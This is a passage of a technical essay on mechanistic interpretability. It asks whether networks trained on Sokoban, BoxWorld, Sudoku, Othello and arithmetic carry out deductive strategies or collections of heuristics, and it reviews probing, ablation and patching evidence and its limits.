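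However, the agent's known mechanism doesn't implement a correct strategy for Sokoban, because nothing in it guarantees a solution, even on easier levels. A full search over board positions would eventually solve every solvable level, whereas the DRC solves about half of the hard ones. That figure somewhat understates the agent's ability, because the hard levels are ones that a similar network had already failed to solve.

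### Planning a path and making a deduction

Finding a path seems different from deducing which box is the bridge. A plan only has to be one sequence of moves that works, while a deduction establishes that something must be true, for example that only this box can be the trap.

Working out a whole sequence of moves before playing is a kind of proof search. In BoxWorld, any winning sequence proves that the Gem is obtainable. An agent that wins by luck has this proof only once it has finished playing, while an agent that plans the whole sequence has it before the first move. If the DRC's plans were complete and reliable, it would be odd to deny that it was reasoning just because its conclusion was a route.

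Planning is weaker at showing that something is impossible. To prove that a push makes the level unsolvable, a planner has to rule out every continuation. The DRC's negative activity shows only that one branch has hit an obstacle. That is a good reason to try another branch, but it doesn't prove that the level can't be solved from there.

A simpler network, which led to the Sokoban research, comes closer to such a proof. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes how it marks the passages of a maze without loops. The network marks a junction negative if all the marks reaching it are negative, and positive if any of them is positive. The first half of this rule is a valid deduction, because if none of the branches leads to a goal, the junction can't lead to one through them. The network finds the path by ruling out where it can't be. So whether a network plans or deduces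 may depend less on the task than on whether its method covers all the alternatives.

An agent could also avoid the bridge by planning, without using a source or a sink. On the usual board of type (3, 2, 5), a player who looks one step ahead can see that opening $B \multimap E$ would put the $C$ key out of reach, and so opens $B \multimap C$ instead. Planning gives the same move as the source and sink strategy and is just as logical, but searching the network for a source and a sink wouldn't reveal it.

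The DRC's mechanism wouldn't be enough for that, however. A push in Sokoban moves a box to a neighbouring square, so a 3-by-3 kernel can represent the result. In BoxWorld, the key from one box may open a lock on the other side of the board. A network with kernels like the Sokoban agent's could plan the walk to the next box, but it would have to connect distant tiles by colour to plan the order of the boxes.

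## A Sudoku network whose deduction rule was traced

The usual way to fill a cell in Sudoku is to rule out every digit except one, which is closer to working out which box is the bridge than the Sokoban agent's route planning is. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) traces part of this elimination in a network that solves 97.5% of new puzzles. The network learned by predicting the moves of a conventional Sudoku program. It isn't an agent trained by reward, which affects what the result can tell us.

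### Naked singles, hidden singles and guesses

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, arranged in nine rows, nine columns and nine 3-by-3 boxes. Some cells start with digits, called clues. The player fills in the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once.

The candidates for an empty cell are the digits that don't yet appear in its row, column or box. If $R$, $C$ and $B$ are the sets of digits already in those three regions, then

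$$\text{candidates} = \{1, \dots, 9\} \setminus (R \cup C \cup B)$$

A smaller grid shows how this works. It uses the digits 1 to 4, and its boxes are the four 2-by-2 corners.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | | | |
| Row 2 | | | | 2 |
| Row 3 | | | 4 | |
| Row 4 | | 3 | | |

The cell in row 1, column 3 is a *naked single*, which means it has exactly one candidate. Its row contains a 1, its column a 4 and its box a 2, so only 3 is left.

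The cell below it has two candidates, 1 and 3, but we can still fill it. Row 2 has no 1 yet, and its two empty cells on the left share a box with the 1 in the corner, so the 1 has to go in column 3. This is a *hidden single*, a digit with only one possible place in some row, column or box.

When neither rule applies, a solver can guess a digit and backtrack if the guess fails. The small grid doesn't require a guess, but suppose a solver tried a 3 in row 1, column 4, where the candidates are 3 and 4. The naked single next to it would then have no candidates, so the solver would have to erase the 3 and try the 4. On a full-sized grid, the contradiction can take much longer to appear. In one example from *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), the solver guesses and fills 34 more cells before it finds one with no candidates.

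The naked-single rule is a proper deduction. A cell must hold one of the nine digits, so if eight are ruled out, it must hold the ninth. This argument by elimination also works outside Sudoku, although the premises here are specific to the puzzle.

### A network that predicts a solver's moves

Kniazev and Fijalkow ran a solver on 2.7 million puzzles and recorded its moves. The solver places all the naked singles it can find, in random order. When there are none left, it places hidden singles, and when there are none of those, it guesses in a cell with the fewest candidates. Each recording, or trace, lists the clues and then the solver's moves, and marks where the clues end, where each guess begins and where a guess fails.

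Each of the 729 possible placements, such as "5 in row 3, column 2", is a single token. The network has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and it learned to predict the next token from the earlier ones. On 150,000 held-out puzzles, it filled 98.4% of cells correctly.

At each token, the network keeps a running vector of 576 numbers. In each layer, the attention heads add to this vector, and then a block of 3,456 neurons adds to it again. After the last layer, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token by taking the dot product of the vector with that token's learned output vector. The softmax function, which also produces the attention weights, then turns the logits into probabilities.

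Only differences between logits matter, since adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7, and raising it by 3 multiplies them by about 20.

### What the middle layers contain

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on the running vector at the end of the clues. Probes for the digit in a particular cell were right at most about 80% of the time. Probes for whether a digit is present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers for all 243 combinations of region and digit. Probes for whether a digit is a candidate in a given cell were also perfect in layers 4 to 6.

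The network therefore seems to organise the board by region instead of by cell, which makes sense, since the rules are about regions. Knowing which digits each region contains is enough to work out the candidates, because a digit is a candidate in an empty cell exactly when it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. But it isn't enough to work out what a cell contains, because a digit can be in all three regions without being in that cell.

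The directions of the candidate probes fit this account closely. Suppose the direction for "5 is a candidate here" is the sum of three perpendicular parts of equal length, one each for the row, the column and the box. Then the directions for two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if the cells share one region and 2/3 if they share two. At layer 6, the measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and the directions for cells that shared no region were nearly perpendicular.

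These facts don't require deduction, though. A digit appears at most once in a row, so the network can compute whether row 3 contains a 5 by adding up contributions from the clues. In Clift and colleagues' terms, this is closer to perception than to reasoning, like noticing that two boxes have orange locks.

The regional facts also have to stay up to date as the grid fills. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the same probes later in the trace, the share of exactly correct readings fell towards zero. They attribute this to the probes' cut-offs, which were set on nearly empty grids where most digits were absent. A measure that ignores the cut-offs depends only on whether the probe scores present digits higher than absent ones. It stayed at 1.0 throughout for the middle layers, so the information was still there.

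### Heads that rule digits out

Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one box, or to three neighbouring rows or columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow also measured what these heads pass on, which attention patterns alone don't show, by multiplying each head's contribution to the running vector by the output vectors. For example, a head that attends to a column lowers the logits for placing a 5 there if the column already contains one, and raises them if it doesn't.

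They then replaced the output of three such heads with its average over other puzzles. If a head helps to enforce the rules in its region, illegal placements there should get higher logits without it. As a control, they measured the change in logits for illegal placements in a region of the same type that the head doesn't specialise in.

| Head's region | Change in illegal logits there | Change in the control region |
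|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Box 5 (the centre) | +0.94 | −0.11 |

An increase of this size multiplies the odds of an illegal move by roughly 2.5 to 5.5 if the other logits don't change. That may not be enough to make the network break the rules, and Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report how often it did. They also tested only three of the 64 heads. Still, the effects appeared where expected, and the logits in the control regions moved slightly in the opposite direction.

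### The 91 neurons

The last layer's neurons complete the process. Just before they act, the correct digit already has the highest logit of the nine digits in its cell for 98.77% of naked singles. At that point the network has mostly determined which digit belongs in the cell, but not yet which cell to fill next.

To find neurons that respond to naked singles, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared each neuron's average activity when a particular cell had one candidate with its highest average for any other number of candidates. The difference was close to zero for nearly all neuron-cell pairs. They set a cut-off at 3 and found 91 neurons above it, two for each of ten cells and one for each of the other 71. Each fires only when its cell is a naked single.

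When such a neuron fires, it raises the logits of all nine placements in its cell by almost the same amount and hardly affects other cells. It doesn't have to favor one digit, because the correct one already has the highest logit in the cell.

The best test used 1,000 boards with two naked singles. Kniazev and Fijalkow identified the neuron or neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill, and replaced their activity with its average. The logit for that move fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other naked single rose by about 0.7. The network normally divides its probability fairly evenly between the two moves, so the intervention removed practically all of the chosen move's probability.

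The drop of 11.4 is larger than the average boost of 3.00 that Kniazev and Fijalkow report for these neurons, probably because the 3.00 is the boost per unit of activity. They calculated it from the neurons' output weights. The two numbers agree if the activity is nearly 4, which is plausible given the cut-off.

The Sudoku network gives much better evidence of deduction than the arrows between keys and locks in BoxWorld. The rule is explicit and correct on every board. Specific neurons respond to the rule's condition, and removing one of them stops the network from applying the rule in one cell but not in another. The second naked single is an especially good control because it is on the same board in the same run, so general damage to the network would have affected it too.

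The search also left little room for matching so flexible that it can find any algorithm in any network. The researchers looked at individual neurons with a single cut-off and didn't fit a map to make them match the rule.

### A step that is still missing

The paper's abstract calls the result an "end-to-end algorithmic account", which seems too strong. We know that the middle layers contain the regional facts and that the last layer has neurons for naked singles, but nobody has shown how the network gets from those facts to those neurons.

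The small grid shows why this isn't trivial. The naked single in row 1, column 3 has three regional facts, because its row, column and box each contain a different digit. The cell to its right also has three, because its row contains a 1 and both its column and its box contain a 2, but it has two candidates. A neuron that only added up the regional facts would respond to both cells the same way. To tell them apart, the network has to count a digit once even if two regions rule it out, which is the central step in working out how many candidates are left.

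The network evidently recognises the last remaining candidate, since the 91 neurons fire at the right times. Kniazev and Fijalkow show when those neurons fire and how they affect the output, but not how their inputs make this recognition possible.

They also acknowledge that they don't fully explain how the heads select what to attend to. This gap is probably less serious, because every placement token specifies its row and column, so a head could favour columns 4 to 6 in the same way on every board. But in BoxWorld, the tiles that matter are in different places each time.

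The network also differs from people in having a separate detector for each cell. A person who understands naked singles can apply the rule to any cell, including one in a larger grid. The Sokoban agent is more like a person in this respect, because its kernels apply the same weights at every square. The Sudoku network's rule works across boards, which is the main requirement in Clift and colleagues' definition, but the network has to learn it separately for each cell.

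### How specific is the patching test?

The experiments on the three ablated heads and the 91 neurons had good controls, but the evidence that the network uses the regional facts found by the probes is weaker.

Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards at the end of the clues, along with the next step of the trace, in which the solver places some digit $d$ in a cell. They copied three components of the running vector from the later step to the earlier one, namely those along the probe directions for "$d$ is in this row", "$d$ is in this column" and "$d$ is in this box":

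$$x' = x_{\text{before}} + \sum_{S} \big(\hat{w}_S \cdot x_{\text{after}} - \hat{w}_S \cdot x_{\text{before}}\big)\, \hat{w}_S$$

Here $\hat{w}_S$ is the probe direction for region $S$, scaled to length 1. If the network uses these directions, the change should make placing $d$ look illegal and lower its logit, which averaged 16.8 beforehand.

| Layer patched | Fall in the logit | Runs in which the top move changed | Runs in which the new top move was valid |
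|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 1 | 8.7 | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 15.1 | 99.3% | 72.3% |
| 3 | 23.7 | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 24.8 | 99.7% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 99.7% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 21.8 | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| 7 | 19.2 | 99.3% | 60.7% |

The logit falls most in the middle layers, as we'd expect. But it also falls by 14 in the first layer, where, according to the same paper, the regional representation doesn't exist yet. The patch must be doing something else there, and it may be doing the same in later layers.

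The patch may carry over the identity of the last move. If the later vector comes from the token for placing $d$, as the description suggests, then even in the first layer it contains a lot of information about that token. The network never needs to make the same placement twice in a row, so copying this information could suppress the move without carrying any information about rows, columns or boxes.

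The patch could also affect the output directly. Each layer adds to the running vector, so a change made in the first layer stays in that vector unless a later layer cancels it. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that placements with the same digit and a shared region have similar output vectors. If the probe directions overlap with these output vectors, the patch would change the target's logit even if no later layer used the regional facts. One could calculate this direct effect and subtract it.

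The replacement moves don't settle the matter either. With patches in the middle layers, the new top move was valid on the original board in about three quarters of cases. Kniazev and Fijalkow take this to suggest that the patched state stays coherent, but the figure was almost as high in the first layer. A patch that changed only the three intended facts should also leave plenty of other legal moves, so the roughly one quarter of new moves that were invalid suggest some side effects.

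The paper reports no control with random directions. Adding a random change of the same length would be a good control, but it might do little simply because the network ignores most directions. A better control would mark a different digit as present in the same three regions, which should suppress that digit and leave $d$ alone. The table appears to number the layers from 0, while most of the paper numbers them from 1. If so, the jump from 15.1 to 23.7 happens at exactly the layer where the probes first find a stable representation, which is encouraging. The extra fall of about 9 would then be a fairer estimate of the specific effect than the full 25.

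### What the solver's traces teach

The traces already contained the strategy, because most of the solver's moves are naked or hidden singles. A network that predicts those moves well therefore has to be good at recognising such cells.

In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) showed how much this helps. They trained an eight-layer network of the same dimensions on 1.8 million Sudoku puzzles, changing only the order in which the training solutions listed the cells.

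| Order in training | Cells correct | Whole puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.6% | 7.2% |
| The solver's order | 94.2% | 87.2% |

All three kinds of training data contained the correct answers, but only the solver's order showed which cells a player could work out at each point. Without that information, the network solved almost no puzzles.

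Shah and colleagues then let the solver choose the easiest cell at every step, so that the network only had to supply the digit. The network trained on the solver's order got 99.0% of cells right. The one trained on random orders got only 54.6%, so besides attempting hard cells too early, it had never properly learned the easy deductions. The better network's main remaining difficulty was choosing a cell, which the 91 neurons in Kniazev and Fijalkow's network do for naked singles.

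Calling this pure imitation of reasoning would be slightly unfair, because the traces show which digits the solver placed but not why. Shah and colleagues' solver used seven strategies, only two of which place a digit. The other five eliminate candidates, and those steps never appear in the training data.

Their network nevertheless seems to have learned something about candidates. When the solver had n candidates for an empty cell, Shah and colleagues took the n digits with the highest logits and compared the two sets. On puzzles that the network solved, the average overlap was 93% with 35 cells filled and 99% with 75 filled. Taking the number of candidates from the solver makes a high overlap easier to reach, and the comparison doesn't test whether the network uses the rest of the set to choose its moves.

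Different traces can also teach different strategies for the same puzzles. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes a model that can run its layers in different orders. Its training data contained solutions to each puzzle by five strategies, including repeated sweeps for naked singles, a search for hidden singles, and systematic backtracking. When the experimenters made the model run its layers in particular sequences, it followed the expected strategy and solved the puzzle with close to 100% accuracy. So the rules of Sudoku don't determine which procedure a network learns, and the naked-single neurons may result in large part from a solver that always placed naked singles first.

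The comparison with Clift and colleagues' agent is limited because the two were trained differently. The Sudoku network learned from millions of examples of a correct player's moves, while their agent learned from rewards for opening correct boxes. The Sudoku result shows that a transformer can carry out a deductive rule and that researchers can find that rule, but not that training by reward would produce one.

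### Hidden singles and backtracking

Kniazev and Fijalkow traced only the easiest rule. Their network must also handle hidden singles somehow, since its solver places them whenever it runs out of naked singles, but they don't identify the mechanism.

Finding a naked single requires counting the digits that could go in one cell, whereas finding a hidden single requires counting the cells in one region that could take a given digit. A similar scan could look for neurons that fire when a digit has exactly one place left in a region, though it would have to check 243 combinations of digit and region instead of 81 cells. The ablation could use the same kind of control, with two hidden singles on one board.

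Nobody has traced the network's backtracking either, and here the training data could encourage a shortcut. The correct next move depends only on the current board, but the network receives the whole history, including abandoned guesses. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) argues that networks trained on such histories can learn to rely on the path to the current state instead of the state itself. Its example is 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in which all the conditions on a list must be made true at once. The history isn't necessary there, since a small network given only the current state solves the study's problems almost perfectly.

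We could test the Sudoku network for this by reaching the same board both directly and after a failed guess. A network that follows the rules should assign similar probabilities to the same moves in both cases. If the regional probes still detected digits from the abandoned guess, that would show where the problem was.

In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos showed how useful guessing is. They trained the same eight-layer design on traces with naked singles, hidden singles, guesses and backtracking, and it solved 98.9% of random puzzles. The network from Shah and colleagues, trained only on puzzles that their solver could finish without guessing, solved about 67% of a comparable set.

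In a second version, Giannoulis and colleagues allowed only one guess at a time and restarted whenever it didn't lead to a solution. This version solved 99.8% of puzzles. A useful guess must be correct and must also let the two simple rules finish the grid. The network learned during training which guesses had this property, without being given a rule for recognising them. It needed a median of 1.5 guesses, while an imaginary player who knows the whole solution and correctly fills in a random empty cell would need 2.3. The network has evidently learned something about which cells allow the simple rules to finish the grid. This mechanism would be very interesting to trace, because the researchers couldn't simply look for a rule they had put into the solver.

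### Sudoku networks that never saw a trace

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) learns Sudoku from puzzles and their solutions, with no intermediate moves. It has 27 million parameters and repeatedly updates an internal state, which it can decode into a complete answer after each round. It solves 55% of a set of very hard puzzles.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested HRM on puzzles made by erasing one row, or even one cell, from a finished grid. HRM sometimes failed when only one cell was empty. Such a cell is a naked single, which anyone who knows the rules can fill immediately, so HRM had no version of the rule that worked on every board.

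HRM failed because it had trained only on very hard puzzles and a nearly full grid was unfamiliar, not because it lacked reasoning altogether. When Ren and Liu added easier versions of the training puzzles, the failures on simple puzzles disappeared, but accuracy on the hard ones rose only to 59.9%.

Another of Ren and Liu's experiments is harder to explain away. Renaming the digits of a Sudoku, for instance by swapping all the 1s and 7s, doesn't change its logic. They gave HRM nine renamed copies of each puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs that reached a stopping point. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. If HRM had used a method that ignored the names of the digits, all the copies of a puzzle would have succeeded or failed together, and the vote would have changed nothing. This directly tests whether a rule depends on the particulars of the board, and a similar test with permuted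 colours would be easy to run in bridge BoxWorld.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to be guessing. On individual puzzles, its error often stays level for many rounds and then suddenly drops to zero, and sometimes the model settles on a wrong answer. "Guessing" may be too simple a description, since each attempt has to come close to satisfying a great many constraints at once, but a gradual chain of deductions would lower the error step by step.

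Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe HRM more favourably, as gradually refining a solution while taking the constraints into account. Averaging probably explains part of the disagreement. If the error on each puzzle drops suddenly but at a different time, the average error over many puzzles falls smoothly. Ren and Liu found both the sudden drops on individual puzzles and the smooth fall in the average.

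Rodrigues and Kang also ran the control missing from Kniazev and Fijalkow's patching. Their linear probes detected whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule with about 88% accuracy. Removing the probe directions from HRM's state changed its answers very little, and removing random directions had a comparable effect. The probes had found real information, but in directions that seem to have no special importance for solving the puzzle.

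Rodrigues and Kang then tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.6 percentage points. Removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4 points, a difference well within chance. Removing HRM's whole high-level state at every step lowered it by 19.3 points. So the state matters, but they found no small set of features that accounted for most of its effect.

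The comparison is too uneven to show that training on solver traces produces neat rules and training on answers alone doesn't. HRM has a different architecture and was trained on much harder puzzles, for which naked singles may be of little use, and Rodrigues and Kang searched for features in a different way. Kniazev and Fijalkow's scan for neurons that fire when a particular cell has one candidate left would be simple to repeat on HRM, both before and after adding the easier puzzles that fixed its failures on nearly finished grids.

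## What follows when no strategy, or only part of one, is found

### Why a search can fail

Clift and colleagues didn't find a correct strategy in their agent's attention, and Rodrigues and Kang found no small set of features behind HRM's Sudoku answers. Neither result shows that the network doesn't reason, because a search can fail even when the network does reason.

A search can fail because the searchers were looking for the wrong strategy. For example, an agent that avoids the bridge by planning ahead has no source or sink for them to find.

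The strategy may also be spread over many components. HRM's training method adjusts the weights using only the last step of the computation. Rodrigues and Kang suspected that this might cause the spread, so they trained another copy using all the steps. In that copy, removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 29.64 percentage points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 29.63. Removing features now had a large effect, but ranking them by activity still didn't identify the important ones.

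Rodrigues and Kang offer two explanations for the failed search. HRM may have to pack so much into one state that no feature is separate from the others, or activity may be the wrong way to rank features. The search doesn't show whether the problem lies in the network or the method. Cruder interventions did work. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced HRM's high-level state with the state from another puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle's clues. So they found where HRM holds its developing solution, but not the steps that produce it.

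How much a failure should change our minds depends on how often the method succeeds when there is something to find. Let $p$ be the probability we gave the strategy before the search, $s$ the chance that the method finds it if it's there, and $f$ the chance that the method "finds" it when it isn't. After a failed search, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and $f$ is 0.05. If the method finds 95% of the strategies that are there ($s$ = 0.95), a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 5%. If it finds only 30% of them, the probability falls to 42%, so we've learned very little. Clift and colleagues report no estimate of $s$ for looking at attention plots.

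### Networks with a planted algorithm

We can estimate $s$ by running the same method on networks that we know contain a particular algorithm. The tool Tracr builds such networks by translating a short program directly into a transformer's weights. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that these networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share neurons, so a method could do well on them and still fail on a trained network.

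InterpBench is a collection of 86 more realistic transformers, 85 of which contain algorithms from Tracr programs. To train these, Gupta and colleagues started from an existing technique that turns the interchange intervention into a training method. They assigned a component of the network to each step of the algorithm. During training, they swapped a component's activity between two inputs, made the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and penalised the network if its output differed from the algorithm's.

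This leaves a loophole, because components without an assigned step can still contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that is supposed to compute $3x + 2$ in one assigned node. The network can give perfect answers and pass every swap even though two other nodes also affect the output. To close the loophole, they also swapped the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. They trained the 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data.

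They then tested five automatic methods for finding the components that carry out a task. One of these, ACDC, removes connections whose absence makes little difference. It clearly beat a version of Subnetwork Probing that selects whole components ($p \approx 0.0004$), although an earlier comparison on networks without planted algorithms had been much less clear. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of many patches at once, did poorly, but a version with a more careful gradient calculation was competitive with ACDC. A researcher who had used only the plain version might have blamed the network for the method's failure.

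InterpBench probably gives too high an estimate of $s$ for ordinary networks, because its networks are easier to search. Each one performs a single task, so it has too few features for them to share neurons, and its training forces each step into its own component.

Nobody has reported a test like this for bridge BoxWorld, but the simplicial agent is small enough to make one practical. Researchers could train some copies of the network to use the source and sink strategy, with the two pairs in assigned places, and train others to use a shortcut. Someone who didn't know which was which would then study their attention plots. The first group would give an estimate of $s$ and the second an estimate of $f$. Ten copies of each would give only rough first estimates. Even if the person recognised the strategy in all ten copies that had learned it, the true rate could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence).

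### A bag of heuristics

A network may also use many narrow rules, each covering a few situations, instead of a correct general strategy or a single shortcut. It may play well because the rules together usually produce the right answer. In that case, even a perfect method would not find a single procedure.

The best-known example from a game is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello from the list of moves so far. In Othello, a player must place a piece so that it and another of their pieces trap a straight line of the opponent's pieces, which the player then flips. Researchers showed that probes could read the board from the network's activity, and that editing this activity changed the network's predictions to match the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering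 the board. These results show that the networks represent the board but don't explain how they compute it.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examined the computation and describes rules such as, roughly, "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to belong to the opponent". This rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 already belongs to the player to move. In those cases later layers correct the mistake, so the network takes longer to identify the right owner.

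The researchers listed 1,036 patterns of pieces that make a move legal. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99 over 60,000 boards. In three of the middle layers, neurons that were each tied to a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns at the same F1 threshold. Including all neurons and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%.

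These percentages measure how many patterns have a matching neuron, not how much of the network's play the neurons explain. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Other neurons may detect the same pattern, or the neurons may matter less than their accuracy suggests. The researchers hadn't yet tested whether the rules together reproduce the network's moves, but they planned to try rebuilding the network by hand. They called the bag of heuristics their "best guess" and didn't rule out a single short algorithm alongside it.

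Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, measured more of the behaviour. They studied how four language models, mainly Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, complete sums like "226 − 68 =". They used patching to find the components that matter, then replaced everything else with its average. To score the result, they divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit. If $\text{NL}$ is this ratio, the faithfulness of a set of components $c$ is

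$$F(c) = \frac{\text{NL}(c) - \text{NL}(\text{nothing})}{\text{NL}(\text{whole model}) - \text{NL}(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every component has its average output. A set that contributes nothing scores 0, and a set that does as well as the whole model scores 1. Their components scored 0.96 on average over the four arithmetic operations. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of them) were enough for a high score.

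Most of these neurons seem to follow simple patterns, or heuristics. One is highly active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For each operation, an automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one heuristic. A match required an overlap of at least 0.6 between the problems that activate the neuron and those the heuristic covers. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the combined heuristics explain most of the models' accuracy, and that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

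The 0.96 shows which components are sufficient but not what they compute, so it doesn't establish this by itself. It also comes only from sums that the model gets right. But a later result fits their conclusion, because the closely related model that Sutter, Yao and colleagues studied hardly needed its supposed carry variable to add.

### When many local rules amount to a strategy

A reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested in a comment that a list of narrow rules may still be a strategy if one short description generates the whole list. For example, a program that finds legal moves may consist of a few nested loops, but a processor that runs it performs a long series of local checks. A network that does all the checks at once may be carrying out the same algorithm in parallel, even though an observer sees hundreds of seemingly unrelated neurons and no loop.

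The 1,036 Othello patterns pass this test easily, because one sentence is enough to generate the whole list. Each pattern consists of an empty square, a direction, and a line of one or more opposing pieces that ends in one of the player's own. The board fits 672 such lines along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, for a total of 1,036. Of these, 76 require one of the four central squares to be empty, but those squares hold pieces from the start, so only 960 patterns (92.7%) can ever make a move legal. Coverage of 90.6% is therefore close to complete.

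The rules for working out who owns each piece are a harder case because the example with A4 is sometimes false. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later analysis from a bachelor's thesis, describes rules for flipped pieces that share a form, in which a certain number of pieces need flipping in a certain direction before the line reaches a particular tile. If rules of this form account for the network's board, this part of its computation also has a short description.

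The network's design may also prevent a more orderly method. Another commenter noted that the simplest way to work out the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, one per move, while Othello-GPT has only eight layers. A third pointed out that the network can't use its full representation of an earlier board to compute the next one, because that representation is complete only in a late layer. Under these limits, partial and sometimes mistaken rules may be close to the best the network can do.

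A short description isn't enough for logical reasoning, however, because a short rule can be wrong. A player who combines a source with a sink takes the only box that is in both pairs. The bridge is always in both, so the player can't discard the right box. A language model might narrow down the answer to 226 − 68 in a similar way, if some neurons favoured answers from 150 to 159 and others favoured answers ending in 8. But if a neuron's range only roughly matches the sums that activate it, the model isn't guaranteed to keep the right answer, and getting it depends on enough neurons being right at once.

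In bridge BoxWorld, a network could have a separate detector for every possible bridge. With 20 colours, that would be 380 detectors, one for each ordered pair of different colours. Each would respond when its lock colour is on two locks, its key colour is on two keys, and one box has both. Together, these narrow detectors would form a correct rule for finding the bridge at the start of a game. To test this, we could describe the detectors for half of the pairs, then use the description to predict which neurons respond to the other pairs and how the agent plays when we remove those neurons. If the predictions failed, or if each pair needed its own exceptions, it would be more accurate to call the network a collection of heuristics.

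### Is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model guessing?

Ren and Liu base their view that HRM is guessing partly on its mistakes on nearly finished grids. HRM often found the right answer in the first rounds and then changed it, and it kept a correct answer on such puzzles only about 75% of the time. Yet the training method assumes that HRM stops updating its state once it has the solution.

Ren and Liu also traced HRM's internal state as it worked on hard puzzles. The state often stayed near a point that gives a wrong answer, with the error level, before jumping to the point that gives the right answer. In some runs it never left the wrong point. When they started HRM close to the right point, it needed only one or two rounds to get there. They concluded that HRM settles on the first stable point it reaches, whether or not that point is a solution.

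They suggest that these false solutions are places where small changes make the grid worse. To measure this, they counted the extra copies of each digit in every row, column and box:

$$E = \sum_{\text{regions}} \; \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(\text{count of } d - 1,\; 0)$$

In their example, $E$ rises slightly between the false solution and the true one before it drops to zero. They warn that it would be premature to say HRM minimises $E$. $E$ also doesn't depend on the clues. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) shows a related Sudoku network settling on a grid that satisfies every row, column and box rule but changes one of the given digits. $E$ is zero for that grid, even though it doesn't solve the given puzzle.

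If HRM is guessing, more guesses should improve its accuracy. Besides renaming the digits, Ren and Liu took a vote across ten copies of the model saved in the later part of training, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 64.2%. Voting across both the copies and the renamed puzzles gave 85.4%, and adding easier training puzzles raised it to 96.9%. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), a later model reached 98.75% on the same set by choosing among many runs with added noise.

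These gains show that HRM's attempts are unreliable and that its errors differ between attempts, but a system that reasons unreliably would show the same gains. For example, a person who sometimes slips in long division does better by repeating the calculation and taking the most common result.

Work on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simplified successor to HRM, also suggests that the standard test understates what these networks can do. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 very hard puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in one version and from 74.4% to 91.9% in the other, so more than two thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished computations. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) finds that many other wrong answers come from runs that get stuck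 in a bad region, and adds noise so that different runs settle in different places.

But extra steps would help an agent that guesses as well as one that reasons. Krishna and colleagues also found that solutions still arrive suddenly. For 99.3% of the puzzles that the first version of TRM solved late, the high-level state changed more at the solving step than at any earlier one.

The timing of the late solutions is more informative. It rules out the simplest kind of guessing, in which every puzzle unsolved after step 16 has the same small chance of being solved at each later step. The first version solved 283 of the 408 remaining puzzles by step 512, which would require a chance of about 0.24% per step. Half of the late solutions would then come after step 195, but the actual median was step 62. A guesser could still produce the same timing if some puzzles were much easier to guess than others.

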